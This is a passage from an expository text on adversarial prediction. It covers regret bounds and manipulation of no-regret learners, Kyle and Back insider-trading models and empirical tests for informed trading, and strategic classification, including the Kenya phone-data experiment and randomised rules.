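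With these two rules, the predictor no longer does very badly on the alternating sequence. After each 0, it slightly favours 0, but the next term is 1. It therefore makes about 29 more mistakes in 10,000 rounds than the 5,000 that either rule makes. On a constant sequence, it makes about 30 mistakes because it takes time to stop following the wrong rule.

Leshem extended the method to an infinite set, the primitive-recursive rules. These are programs in which the number of times each loop can repeat is limited before the loop starts, so they always finish. The predictor adds the rules to its mixture gradually, and its regret against any one of them eventually grows only in proportion to √n. The bound also includes an initial 2ᵉ mistakes for rule number e on the list, which is about a million for rule 20. By the diagonal argument, the predictor cannot itself be one of the rules in this set,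 and no program can achieve the same guarantee against all programs that always finish.

### What the opponent may see

The bound holds against an opponent who knows the rules, their weights, all the predictor's past guesses and the exact probability of its next guess, as long as the opponent doesn't know the outcome of the next random choice. An opponent who learned that outcome first, for example by stealing the seed of the predictor's random number generator, could make every guess wrong. In the model in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026), the opponent also sees the learners' current probabilities and chooses an action before the learners make their random choices.

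The predictor also needs the correct answer after each round, which a detector often can't get because nobody reports the signals it missed.

### Low regret with poor accuracy

A predictor with low regret does nearly as well as the best rule in the set, but that rule may be poor. If the opponent flips a fair coin each time, any predictor makes about 5,000 mistakes on average in 10,000 rounds. The best of 100 unrelated rules will make about 4,875 by luck, so the regret is about 125 even though no predictor could do better on average. Because regret can't be kept below about 125 in this case, the bound of 152 can't be lowered much.

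Regret also compares the rules on the sequence that actually occurred, although an opponent might have reacted differently to another rule. Suppose a guard watches the front door every night while burglars use the back. The guard has high regret because watching the back door would have caught every burglar in that sequence. But if the guard had watched the back door, the burglars would have used the front.

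### Exploiting a patient learner

So far the opponent has wanted only to make the predictor wrong. An opponent with other goals can sometimes make an average profit per round from a low-regret learner without causing it any regret. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a small example. In each round the opponent chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell in the table lists the opponent's payoff and then the learner's.

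| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(The 0.1 stands for a small number that Deng and colleagues let shrink as the game gets longer.)

First suppose the opponent commits to a fixed mixture of Top and Bottom and the learner responds as well as possible. If the opponent plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner chooses Middle and the opponent loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom less often, the learner chooses Right or Left, and the opponent earns at most 0. The opponent's best average payoff from such a commitment is called the Stackelberg value, and here it is 0.

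The opponent can do much better by changing its behaviour halfway through. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far.

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner plays | Opponent earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

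In the first half, the learner builds up a good record for Left, while Middle would have lost 500. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn 1 in every round, but it would need the rest of the game to make up for its earlier losses.

The opponent earns 0.9 per round instead of 0. The learner's total payoff is 0. Always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 450. The learner therefore has no regret, even though it played the wrong action for 450 rounds.

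Deng and colleagues proved that a strategy like this works against any mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely chooses an action whose past total is well below the highest. The weighting method above and several other standard methods are mean-based. Hartline describes an earlier result by Mark Braverman and colleagues (2018), in which a seller exploits the same weakness to capture nearly everything a buyer could gain from repeated auctions.

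A learner does not have this weakness if it has only two actions or the game is zero-sum. In both cases, low regret limits the opponent's average payoff to about the Stackelberg value. A detector that can only flag or pass is therefore safe from this kind of exploitation if it keeps its regret low. Adding a third option, such as sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer, can remove that protection.

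### A stronger condition

The learner's mistake in the example is visible from just the rounds in which it played Right, because Middle would have earned 1 more in each of them. A learner has low swap regret if it could not have earned much more by replacing one action with another in every round where it played the first. In the example, the swap regret is 450.

A learner with low swap regret in effect keeps a separate record for each action. As Hartline explains, when the learner switches from Left to Right, it starts collecting new data for Right, and Middle soon looks better than Right. The losses from the first half no longer matter, so the opponent's plan fails.

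This works in general, as grouping the rounds by the learner's action shows. If swap regret is low, the action in each group is close to the best response to the opponent's average behaviour in that group. The opponent's average payoff in each group is then at most slightly above the Stackelberg value, and so is its average over the whole game. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any low-regret method into one with low swap regret, so any learner who can use the weighting method can get this protection.

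The protection can take a long time to become effective, because a mistake that barely reduces the learner's earnings can greatly increase the opponent's. In an example from Hartline, the opponent earns 1 whenever it plays Up and the learner plays Left, while the learner would have earned, say, 0.01 more by playing Right. The Stackelberg value is 0. If the learner still plays Left half the time, its swap regret is only 0.005 per round, but the opponent earns 0.5 per round.

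### Results since 2025

Keeping ordinary swap regret low does not guarantee that a learner is safe from manipulation in games where players have private information or make several moves in turn. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) introduced a stronger version of swap regret for a broad class that includes such games, and proved that a learner in these games is safe from manipulation exactly when it keeps this stronger regret low.

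When one side's gain is the other's loss, the opponent can still collect a smaller surplus. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) identifies two ways to collect it against a broad family of methods that includes the weighting method. An opponent who plays a fixed strategy gains in proportion to 1/η while the learner is still abandoning bad actions. An opponent who keeps alternating between actions gains in proportion to ηn because the learner reacts late. The learner limits both gains by making η proportional to 1/√n, which leaves a surplus of order √n. The 29 extra mistakes on the alternating sequence, about 0.3% of the rounds, are a surplus of the second kind.

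*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), by the same two researchers, shows that noise in a learner's information is often not enough to protect it from exploitation, even though the opponent cannot predict its reactions exactly. If the learning rate falls over time in the usual way, a fixed strategy gains only a limited total surplus. But an opponent who knows the learner's method and can estimate its average response may still gain on the order of √n, even without seeing the noise.

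Finding the best plan against a learner can be very hard. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), also by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient program can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best possible against a mean-based learner. This holds for games in general, but good plans are easy to compute when one side's gain is the other's loss. The result gives a learner little protection in practice, because it concerns the hardest games and nearly optimal plans. In the game of Deng and colleagues, for example, the opponent only had to play Top for a while and then Bottom.

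Budgets make the learner's task harder. An advertiser who bids in thousands of auctions has to decide whether to spend now or save for later, and no method can guarantee low regret against every sequence of prices. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) nevertheless gives an efficient method that prevents manipulation, in the sense that an opponent can gain at most on the order of √n more than by committing in advance to the best plan with at most two phases. The method also performs well when the opponent's behaviour is stable for long stretches.

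Fikioris and colleagues also describe a simpler defence, keeping the learner's regret low over every stretch of the game and not just overall, which fails even without budgets. In one game with three actions per player, an opponent who switched actions whenever the learner settled on one action still earned about 1/2 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 1/3.

Several learners can be vulnerable together even if each is safe alone. Collina and colleagues showed that the owner of an online marketplace may be able to profit by manipulating the sellers' pricing programs as a group, even if every seller has low swap regret. The sellers could prevent this by sharing secret random numbers, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and the law may restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues also designed programs that protect the group without shared secrets, as long as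 all the sellers use them. In every round, each program has to compute an equilibrium of a game among the sellers, which is believed to take impractically long in large games. The researchers proved that no method can avoid this difficulty in general.

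## Informed traders who hide among other traders

A predictor may know from the start that someone is manipulating its input, and even how. Economists study this case with the stock market model in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985). In the model, an insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth, and noise traders place orders unrelated to its value. The predictor is a market maker, who takes the other side of all the orders and sets the price. The market maker sees only the total of the orders, not who placed them, and sets the price to the best estimate of the share's value given that total. Competition enforces this, because a market maker who charged more would lose customers to a rival.

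The insider's order is the signal, and the noise traders' orders hide it. Qiao and Zhang (2025), in *A New Approach for the Continuous Time Kyle-Back Strategic Insider Equilibrium Problem*, point out that the market maker's price minimizes the average squared error. The price is therefore an ordinary prediction, except that an opponent, the insider, supplies part of the data.

### One round of trading

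Suppose everyone except the insider expects the share's value, v, to be 50 dollars, with a standard deviation of 10 dollars. The noise traders' total order, u, averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Both v and u follow bell curves. The insider learns v and orders x shares without knowing u. The market maker sees only the combined order, y = x + u.

If each share ordered raises the price by λ dollars, the price is 50 + λy. Noise orders average zero, so the insider's expected profit is

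(v − 50 − λx) × x.

A larger order earns a profit on more shares but raises the price of every share. The best order size is x = (v − 50) / (2λ), so the insider's order is proportional to the mispricing, with β = 1/(2λ) shares per dollar.

The market maker knows this rate but not the value. If the insider trades β shares per dollar of mispricing, total orders are β(v − 50) + u. Because both parts follow bell curves, the best estimate of v is a straight line in y, with slope

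λ = βσ_v² / (β²σ_v² + σ_u²),

where σ_v and σ_u are the standard deviations of the value and of the noise orders. Each side's rule is a best response to the other's when both equations hold, which gives

β = σ_u / σ_v and λ = σ_v / (2σ_u).

With the numbers above, the insider trades 100 shares per dollar of mispricing, and each share moves the price by 0.005 dollars. If the share is really worth 60 dollars, the insider buys 1,000 shares. The table shows why a different order would earn less.

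| Shares the insider buys | Average price | Profit per share | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $52.50 | $7.50 | $3,750 |
| 1,000 | $55.00 | $5.00 | $5,000 |
| 1,500 | $57.50 | $2.50 | $3,750 |
| 2,000 | $60.00 | $0 | $0 |

The market maker cannot do better either. The insider and the noise traders contribute equally to the variation in total orders, so when the total is 1,000, the best guess is that 500 came from the insider. The insider orders 500 shares when the share is worth 55 dollars, so the market maker sets the price at 55 dollars.

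Averaged over all possible values, the insider's profit is σ_vσ_u/2, or 5,000 dollars. The noise traders pay for it, since the market maker breaks even on average. The variance of the market maker's estimate of the value falls only from 100 to 50, so the price is still typically off by about 7 dollars. A market maker who mistook all the orders for noise would do much worse, because the price would stay at 50 dollars and the insider could buy without limit.

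Doubling the noise does not make the price less accurate. The insider trades twice as much, each share moves the price half as far, and half of the variance is still hidden. The insider's profit doubles to 10,000 dollars. Kyle notes that the price would become less stable if the insider disliked risk, because the insider would then increase the order by less.

Neither side can commit to a rule in advance. Kyle thought this reasonable for the insider, who trades anonymously and would have a strong incentive to break any promise. A market maker who could commit first to a price that responds less to orders would lose money, but would predict the value better because the insider would trade more.

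### How the two sides might find these rules

The equilibrium describes players who already know each other's rules. Çetin and Larsen (2023), in *Is Kyle's equilibrium model stable?*, asked whether players would reach it by adjusting to each other. The insider starts with some trading rate, the market maker sets the best price rule for it, the insider picks the best rate for that price rule, and so on. With one round of trading, each cycle replaces the rate β with

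½ × (β + σ_u² / (σ_v²β)).

In the example, this process is an ancient method for calculating the square root of 10,000. An insider who starts at 200 shares per dollar moves to 125, then 102.5, then 100.03.

With two rounds of trading, the process still converges from nearby starting points, but each cycle removes only about 2% of the remaining error. With three or more, it can move away from the equilibrium no matter how close it starts. Çetin and Larsen ran a three-round example in which the insider was wrong about the variance of the noise orders by one unit in the tenth decimal place. The process ended at rates at which the insider would sell undervalued shares in the second round. This weakens the case for using Kyle's equilibrium to predict what trading programs would do if they learned only by reacting to each other. It does not affect the result that neither side could gain by deviating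 from the equilibrium on its own.

### Trading all day without changing the pattern

An insider who can trade repeatedly has no reason to use all the information at once. Kyle also analyzed continuous trading, with the same amount of noise spread over a whole day. Each share then moves the price by 0.01 dollars, twice as much as before. But the insider's expected profit also doubles, to 10,000 dollars, because the insider can buy the first shares cheaply and pay more only for later ones. By the end of the day, the price equals the value.

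The effect of each share traded on the price must stay constant throughout the day. If this effect were going to fall, the insider could push the price up with early purchases and then sell the shares at a higher average price than they cost. If it were going to rise, the insider would trade on all the information immediately.

Back (1992), in *Insider Trading in Continuous Time*, extended the result to general distributions of the value and allowed the insider a much wider choice of strategies. For values that follow a bell curve, the insider's equilibrium buying rate is

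100 × (v − p) / (1 − t) shares per day,

where p is the current price and t is the fraction of the day that has passed. If the share is worth 60 dollars and opens at 50, the insider starts at a rate of 1,000 shares a day, or about 2.6 a minute in a trading day of 390 minutes. The noise orders in one minute have a standard deviation of about 51 shares. The insider's orders are therefore lost in the noise at any given moment. But they keep pushing the price towards the value, while the noise has no direction.

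For the price to end at 60 dollars, total orders over the day have to reach 1,000 shares, and the insider makes sure they do. If the noise traders buy 800 shares on balance, the insider buys 200, and if they sell 500, the insider buys 1,500. As the close approaches, the insider responds more strongly to any remaining difference from 1,000.

To the insider, total orders are a Brownian bridge, a random path with a fixed end point. The end point equals 100 shares per dollar of mispricing, so it is random to anyone who doesn't know the value. It follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, exactly as it would if only the noise traders were active.

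The rest of the path also has the same distribution. Suppose we recorded the noise orders on a huge number of days without an insider and sorted the records into piles by the day's total. In effect, the insider uses the value to choose a pile, and the combined orders of the insider and the noise traders then behave like a random record from that pile. Because each pile is chosen exactly as often as noise alone would produce it, the selected records as a whole are indistinguishable from the unsorted ones.

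The total variation distance between total orders with and without an insider is therefore zero. The insider watches the noise and compensates for it, so the usual limits on hiding a signal added to noise do not apply. In the one-round version, the insider can't do this, and total orders have a standard deviation of 1,414 shares, compared with 1,000 without an insider. Anyone who observed many rounds and knew the usual amount of noise could tell that an insider was trading.

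In Back's equilibrium, anyone who assumes there is an insider can still work out the value from total orders, because the insider has steered the total to the corresponding number. But they can't tell from the orders whether there is an insider. Without one, the same pricing rule would produce the same kind of price movements, and the closing price would be unrelated to the value. Only later news about the company could show whether there was an insider.

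In *Dynamic Markov bridges motivated by models of insider trading*, Campi, Çetin and Danilova (2012) treat maximizing profit and staying "inconspicuous" as separate requirements. To maximize the insider's profit, the price must end at the asset's true value. For the strategy to be inconspicuous, total orders must have the same distribution as the noise traders' orders alone. They showed that an insider can sometimes meet both requirements even if the information arrives gradually during the day. Back found that the insider has many equally profitable strategies, so choosing an inconspicuous one doesn't reduce profit. Malware that slows down to avoid a detector, by contrast, gets less done.

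The perfect disguise depends on the model's assumptions. The market maker must know the distributions of the value and the noise, and the insider must be able to trade at an unlimited rate just before the close. Qiao and Zhang note that an insider who risked prosecution would avoid trading so aggressively. They also point out that Back's equilibrium is the only one within certain classes of pricing rules, but it is unclear whether others exist outside those classes.

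### Activist investors who chose their days

Kyle's formulas suggest a way to detect informed trading from public data. The price should react more strongly to orders when insiders know more relative to the noise. Researchers estimate this reaction, called Kyle's lambda, by comparing price changes with the balance of buy and sell orders. They have used it and similar measures as signs of informed trading, usually without being able to check who was informed.

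*Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015) tests the question in its title using informed trades that investors later had to disclose. During the period studied, US law required investors who acquired more than 5% of a company's shares and wanted to influence its management to file a Schedule 13D within ten days, listing their trades over the previous 60 days. Until they file, these activists have valuable private information about their own plans for the company, and they can legally trade on it.

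Jadhav (2016), in a digest also titled *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, reports a sample of 3,126 filings from 1994 to 2010. Share prices rose about 6% more than the market from ten days before a filing to one day after it, which confirms that the information was valuable. On days when the activists traded, they accounted for about a quarter of the volume, and the shares outperformed the market by 0.64%, whereas on other days the shares trailed it by 0.04%.

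The standard measures nevertheless indicated less informed trading on the days when activists were buying. The measured effect of trades on prices was about 30% lower than average. An earlier working paper of the same title (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2012) used 1,725 filings and reported an average lambda, a measure of this effect, of 12.35 on days with activist trades and 16.85 on days without.

The main explanation is that the activists chose when to trade. In a post for Harvard Law School's forum on corporate governance, Fos explains that informed investors buy more when other people are trading heavily, but not enough more to cancel the benefit of the extra cover. Kyle's one-round formulas roughly illustrate the effect. Suppose the noise orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares on quiet days and 4,000 on busy days. The insider then trades 100 shares per dollar of mispricing on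 quiet days and 400 on busy days, while lambda falls from 0.005 to 0.00125. A researcher who compared the days would find that informed trading was heaviest when lambda was lowest.

In one of the working paper's examples, the investor Carl Icahn's firm bought 49.4 million shares of Chesapeake Energy in 2012. It bought on only 18 days of the 60-day period. On those days, a common measure of how far the price moves for each dollar traded was 38% lower than on the other days. At the average price in the month after the filing, the firm had gained about $92 million.

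Activists were also more likely to buy on days when volume was high across the whole stock market, which one investor's purchases in a single company can hardly have caused. This supports the explanation that activists timed their purchases for days of heavy trading. It doesn't rule out that their purchases also increased trading, for example because other investors noticed them and joined in.

The activists also used limit orders, which offer to buy at a stated price and wait for a seller. Most of the measures assume that informed traders are in a hurry and accept whatever price is available. When a seller accepts an activist's limit order, the usual method of classifying trades counts the trade as a sale, although the informed party is buying.

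### Other measures, and insiders in a hurry

Another popular measure, PIN, estimates the probability of informed trading from the numbers of buy and sell orders. Duarte, Hu and Young (2017) found it no more useful for detecting when private information arrives than checking whether trading volume was above average, and volume rises for many unrelated reasons. In *Identifying information asymmetry in securities markets*, Back, Crotty and Li concluded that when an informed trader trades optimally, researchers need both price changes and orders to measure the amount of private information. This fits Back's earlier result that orders alone look the same with or without an insider.

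Activists can also leave traces in other markets. According to *Informed Trading in the Stock Market and Option Price Discovery*, option prices implied smaller future swings in a share's price on days when activists were buying it. The shares became about 10% less volatile after the filings, so option prices had already reflected some of the activists' information.

Informed traders are easier to detect when they have little time to trade. *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?* (Ahern, 2018) examined 410 cases of illegal insider trading in the shares of 312 companies. About half involved mergers and acquisitions, and another 28% earnings announcements. Unlike activists, these insiders usually had no control over when their information became public.

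Before accounting for how soon the information would become public, Ahern found that only lambda was related to insider trading, and it was lower when insiders traded, as in the activist study. With timing included, the measures rose more when insiders had less time to trade. For urgent trades, a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between quoted buying and selling prices was associated with a 26% higher likelihood of insider trading. None of the measures detected insider trading when the information was long-lived.

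Court cases include only insiders who were caught, which could distort these results. If regulators look for unusual prices, a measure based on prices may predict who gets caught rather than who trades. After Ahern allowed for this, the two most reliable measures were the imbalance between buy and sell orders and the correlation between successive orders. Neither would reveal insider trading in Back's equilibrium, but an insider with only a few days to trade may not have time to wait for noise and compensate for it.

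Regulators also have information that Kyle's market maker lacks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission receives tips from the public and can obtain trading, phone and email records. Once it has evidence against one trader, it examines that person's other trades and looks for other people who traded before the same announcement.

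## Designing classifiers for inputs that are chosen to pass

Kyle's market maker sets prices knowing that an insider will trade on any error. A classifier's designer can likewise plan ahead and choose the rule that will be most accurate after people have reacted to it. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced it with the example of a school that selects children by the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts success at school, but parents who learned of the rule could fill an attic with unread books.

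In their model, the designer publishes a rule f that gives each possible set of features a value of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with features x then switches to the features y that maximize

f(y) − c(x, y),

where c(x, y) is the manipulation cost, the cost of changing x into y. Acceptance raises f from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so rejected people change their features only if they can reach an accepted set for less than 2. If Δ(x) is the set they end up with and h(x) is their correct class, the designer wants to maximize

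Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))].

The model assumes that the changes do not affect anyone's real qualifications. It also assumes that the designer keeps to the published rule, which Kyle's market maker could not promise to do.

### Raising the threshold

Suppose test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and people who score 60 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth $1,000 to everyone, and coaching that raises the score but not ability costs $100 per point, so people will pay for at most 10 points.

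With a threshold of 60, everyone between 50 and 60 buys enough points to pass, and the rule misclassifies 10% of people. With a threshold of 70, people between 60 and 70 can profitably buy enough points to pass but people below 60 can't, so the rule misclassifies nobody. However, the qualified people between 60 and 70 pay an average of $500 each. Someone with a score of 60 pays the full $1,000 that acceptance is worth, and so gains nothing overall. Unqualified people pay nothing, so qualified people bear the whole cost of preventing gaming.

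The cheaper the coaching, the higher the threshold has to be.

| Points people can add | Best threshold | Misclassified | Qualified people who must add points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 70 | 0% | 25% |
| 40 | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| 60 | 100 | 20% | 100% |
| 100 | Reject everyone | 40% | – |

Once people can add more than 40 points, the threshold would have to be above the top of the scale. If they can add 100, anyone can get any score, so the designer learns nothing from the score.

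### Many features

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for costs of the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

which they call separable. In the simplest case, every set of features has a price, and changing one set into another costs the difference in price, or nothing if the new set is cheaper. A household with 50 books that wants 100 pays for 50 more.

With such costs, anyone who can reach any accepted set of features can reach the one with the lowest price, so the designer loses nothing by using a single threshold on price. The algorithm tries every threshold that would change a decision on the training examples, calculates who would pass after changing their features, and keeps the threshold with the fewest errors. The number of examples it needs depends on the desired precision, not on the number of features. The algorithm works even if the correct classes follow a pattern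 too complicated for ordinary methods to learn efficiently.

The rule is guaranteed to come close to the best accuracy possible under gaming, but that accuracy may still be poor. It makes the same decision for any two people whose features are equally hard to acquire, whatever else those features indicate about them.

In *PAC-learning for Strategic Classification*, Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2023) consider separable costs unrealistic because they make the change between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. If one student has 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature, and another has the opposite scores, a separable cost implies that at least one of them could get the other's scores for free. In reality, both would have to work for them. Hardt and colleagues also have a method for costs that combine several separable ones, but its running time grows exponentially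 with the number of separable costs combined.

Finding the best combination of features to accept is NP-hard for general costs, even if the designer knows everyone's correct class and the costs behave like ordinary distances. If the designer accepts a set of features so that one qualified person can reach it, unqualified people nearby may reach it too. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding the best combination can be as hard as solving a standard logic puzzle with many conflicting conditions. Their proof rules out an efficient method that always comes within a certain margin of the optimum, where the margin shrinks as the population grows. It leaves open whether an efficient method could always come within, say, one percentage point.

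The difficulty of designing a classifier also depends on what people want from it. When US health authorities set simple rules for COVID-19 tests, some people with paid leave wanted a test, while some without it avoided one for fear of losing income. Sundaram and colleagues studied linear rules, assuming that any given change to an input is equally hard for everyone. They found an efficient method for when every unqualified person wants acceptance more than any qualified person does. With arbitrary preferences, the problem is NP-hard, so designing for a public with mixed motives can be harder than designing for pure adversaries.

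Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They based the cost of each change, such as removing a link to malware, on the income a spammer would lose by making it. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were only roughly right and spammers changed their reviews little. But they simulated the spammers' reactions, so the test could not show whether real spammers would react this way.

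### Unequal costs

Now suppose that two groups have the same spread of scores, but coaching costs group A $100 a point and group B $50. Members of group A can add 10 points and members of group B can add 20. A threshold of 70 classifies everyone in group A correctly but admits unqualified members of group B with scores from 50 to 60. A threshold of 80 classifies everyone in group B correctly but rejects a quarter of group A's qualified members, those with scores between 60 and 70.

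A designer who wants the highest overall accuracy will choose the threshold that suits the larger group. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) proved a similar result in one setting. For a wide range of costs, the minority always got less accurate decisions, whether its costs were higher or lower than the majority's. These errors hurt a high-cost minority more, because its qualified members are rejected, while a low-cost minority's unqualified members are accepted.

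Researchers measure the burden on qualified people in two ways, which can rank groups in opposite orders. Milli and colleagues (2019) defined social burden as the least a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, whether or not they spend it. Braverman and Garg count only what qualified people actually spend, which they call the cost of strategy. With a threshold of 80, the social burden averages $500 per qualified person in group A and $250 in group B, while the cost of strategy is $125 in group A and $250 in group B. Group A's burden appears lighter by the second measure only because its members between 60 and 70 have given up on being accepted and spend nothing.

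Hu and colleagues (2019) showed that subsidizing the group with higher costs can leave that group worse off. In the example, this can happen when group A is the majority, so the threshold is 70 and its qualified members spend $125 each on average. Suppose a subsidy then halves their price to $50 a point. Everyone can now add 20 points, so the designer raises the threshold to 80, and group A's qualified members spend $250 each on average to get the same result as before.

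Separate thresholds of 70 and 80 would classify both groups perfectly. But the designer would have to treat people differently by group, which the law may forbid.

### Measuring manipulation costs in Kenya

So far we have assumed that the designer knows what each change costs. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured these costs in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The experiment used an app built to resemble those of digital lenders, which decide on small loans from data about how applicants use their phones. A swindler gamed one such lender by using 30 SIM cards to work out its rule, and took $30,000 in a day.

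The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use and set each participant a weekly challenge. In some weeks participants got the same payment whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In others the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.

The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd², so that each further unit costs more than the last. If a rule pays β for each unit, the best change is

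d = β / c.

The table gives some of their estimates of c, and the change that each implies for a reward of one cent per unit.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra units per week |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different person sending a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Some of these estimates are rough. When the researchers measured the response for texts sent directly, they found about 25 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16.

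A standard linear rule predicts a characteristic y, such as income, from natural behaviour x. The robust rule instead predicts it from the behaviour that the rule itself will cause. For a single behaviour, it minimizes the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²,

where α is a constant. If everybody reacted equally, the designer could simply subtract the change. The damage comes from differences between people. The most skilled tenth of participants found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as the least skilled tenth did, so a person with a high count might have a high income or might just be good at gaming. The robust rule therefore tends to put less weight on behaviours that are easy to change.

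For example, the standard rule for income added 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The robust rule added 0.54 cents for each call made and gave no weight to texts received. It deducted 0.11 cents for each text sent and another 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income, were intelligent or had some other characteristic. The researchers randomly assigned the formula that set each participant's pay and whether the participant could see it. Those who could see it got the formula in plain words and sliders for calculating their pay (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*). The formula used whole numbers, such as 5 shillings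 for every 10 calls, because focus groups had found decimals confusing.

The next table shows the typical error for all characteristics together. The error is the difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour (calculated) | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
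| Rule shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule was slightly worse on natural behaviour but 11% better when participants could see the rule, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily have been chance. Compared with keeping the standard rule hidden, showing it to participants raised error by 23%, while switching to the robust rule and showing that raised error by 9.3%.

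Even without gaming, phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income. The experiment therefore shows how gaming affects a weak predictor, and the effect on a good one might be larger or smaller. The model also overestimated how much gaming would hurt the standard rule. It predicted an error of $7.78 when the rule was shown, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule, $4.02, was close.

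Many companies instead keep their rules secret and retrain them regularly. Björkegren and colleagues designed a simulation to show how badly this can go, and in it retraining alternated between two poor rules. Its squared error was above 1,000 in every round they reported, compared with about 7 for the robust rule. In simulations with the costs measured in Kenya, retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

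A designer may not need a large experiment to benefit from cost estimates. The researchers also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would react to the rewards, and the guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, a rule based on the guesses reduced the predicted error for income from $3.88 to $3.64, most of the way to the $3.59 for a rule based on measured costs. Using the guesses made almost no difference for intelligence.

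### Deciding by lot

Random guesses protect a sequence predictor because its opponent cannot know the next guess. In strategic classification, deciding by lottery can also make changing an input not worthwhile.

In an example from Braverman and Garg, half of the population is unqualified. An unqualified person loses 0.5 in utility by changing their features to look qualified, and gains 1 if accepted. Every deterministic rule is 50% accurate, because it accepts or rejects everyone. A better rule accepts everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't. Changing one's features then raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.5, so the expected gain equals the loss and nobody does it. The rule is right about all the qualified people and half of the unqualified, which makes it 75% accurate.

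The same idea makes the test score useful even when people can add up to 100 points. The chance of acceptance can rise by one percentage point for each point of score, from zero at 20 to 80% at 100. An extra point is then worth $10 and costs $10, so nobody gains by buying one. This rule is 76% accurate, compared with 60% for the best fixed rule, which rejects everyone.

A lottery can be worthwhile even when a fixed rule makes no errors. If people can add 10 points through coaching, the chance of acceptance can rise from zero at 55 to 100% at 65. Nobody then pays for coaching, but the lottery misclassifies 2.5% of people. If an error is as bad as losing $1,000, these errors cost an average of $25 per applicant. The fixed threshold of 70 avoids errors, but it makes qualified people pay for coaching that averages $50 across all applicants. Braverman and Garg proved that when errors and wasted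 spending count in this way, at least one of the best rules gives nobody a reason to change their features. Their proof covers a single feature, and the costs of changing it must meet a few natural conditions.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extended the case for lotteries to any number of features. The best lottery is at least as accurate as the best fixed rule, since a designer can give that rule a probability of 1. They argue that a lottery is more accurate if the best fixed rules still make errors and two of them require different changes from the people who game them. Suppose acceptance is worth $1,000 and faking either of two features costs $600. If the designer checks only one known feature, people will fake it. If a coin flip decides which feature to check, faking one costs $600 for a return of $500 on average, and faking both costs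 $1,200 for a return of $1,000, so neither is worthwhile.

The proof assumes that the agents' best response to a rule is also the worst response for the designer. This makes sense if only unqualified people change their features. But a threshold of 70 works only because qualified people who score between 60 and 70 raise their scores to meet it, and uncertainty about the rule could discourage them from doing so.

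Sundaram and colleagues proved that lotteries do not help against adversaries who always want the wrong classification and can change their features within a certain range at no cost. Lotteries deter people by making the gain from manipulation smaller than its cost, so when the cost is zero, even a tiny gain is enough to motivate it. The adversary can choose the input within range that has the best chance of fooling the classifier.

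The most obvious objection to a lottery is that it treats identical people differently. Two applicants who score 60 would be equally qualified, but one might get the loan and the other might not. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require the same outcome for both, and Geary and Gouk acknowledge that regulation may limit lotteries. But a fixed threshold of 70 also treats equally qualified people differently if some can't afford coaching.

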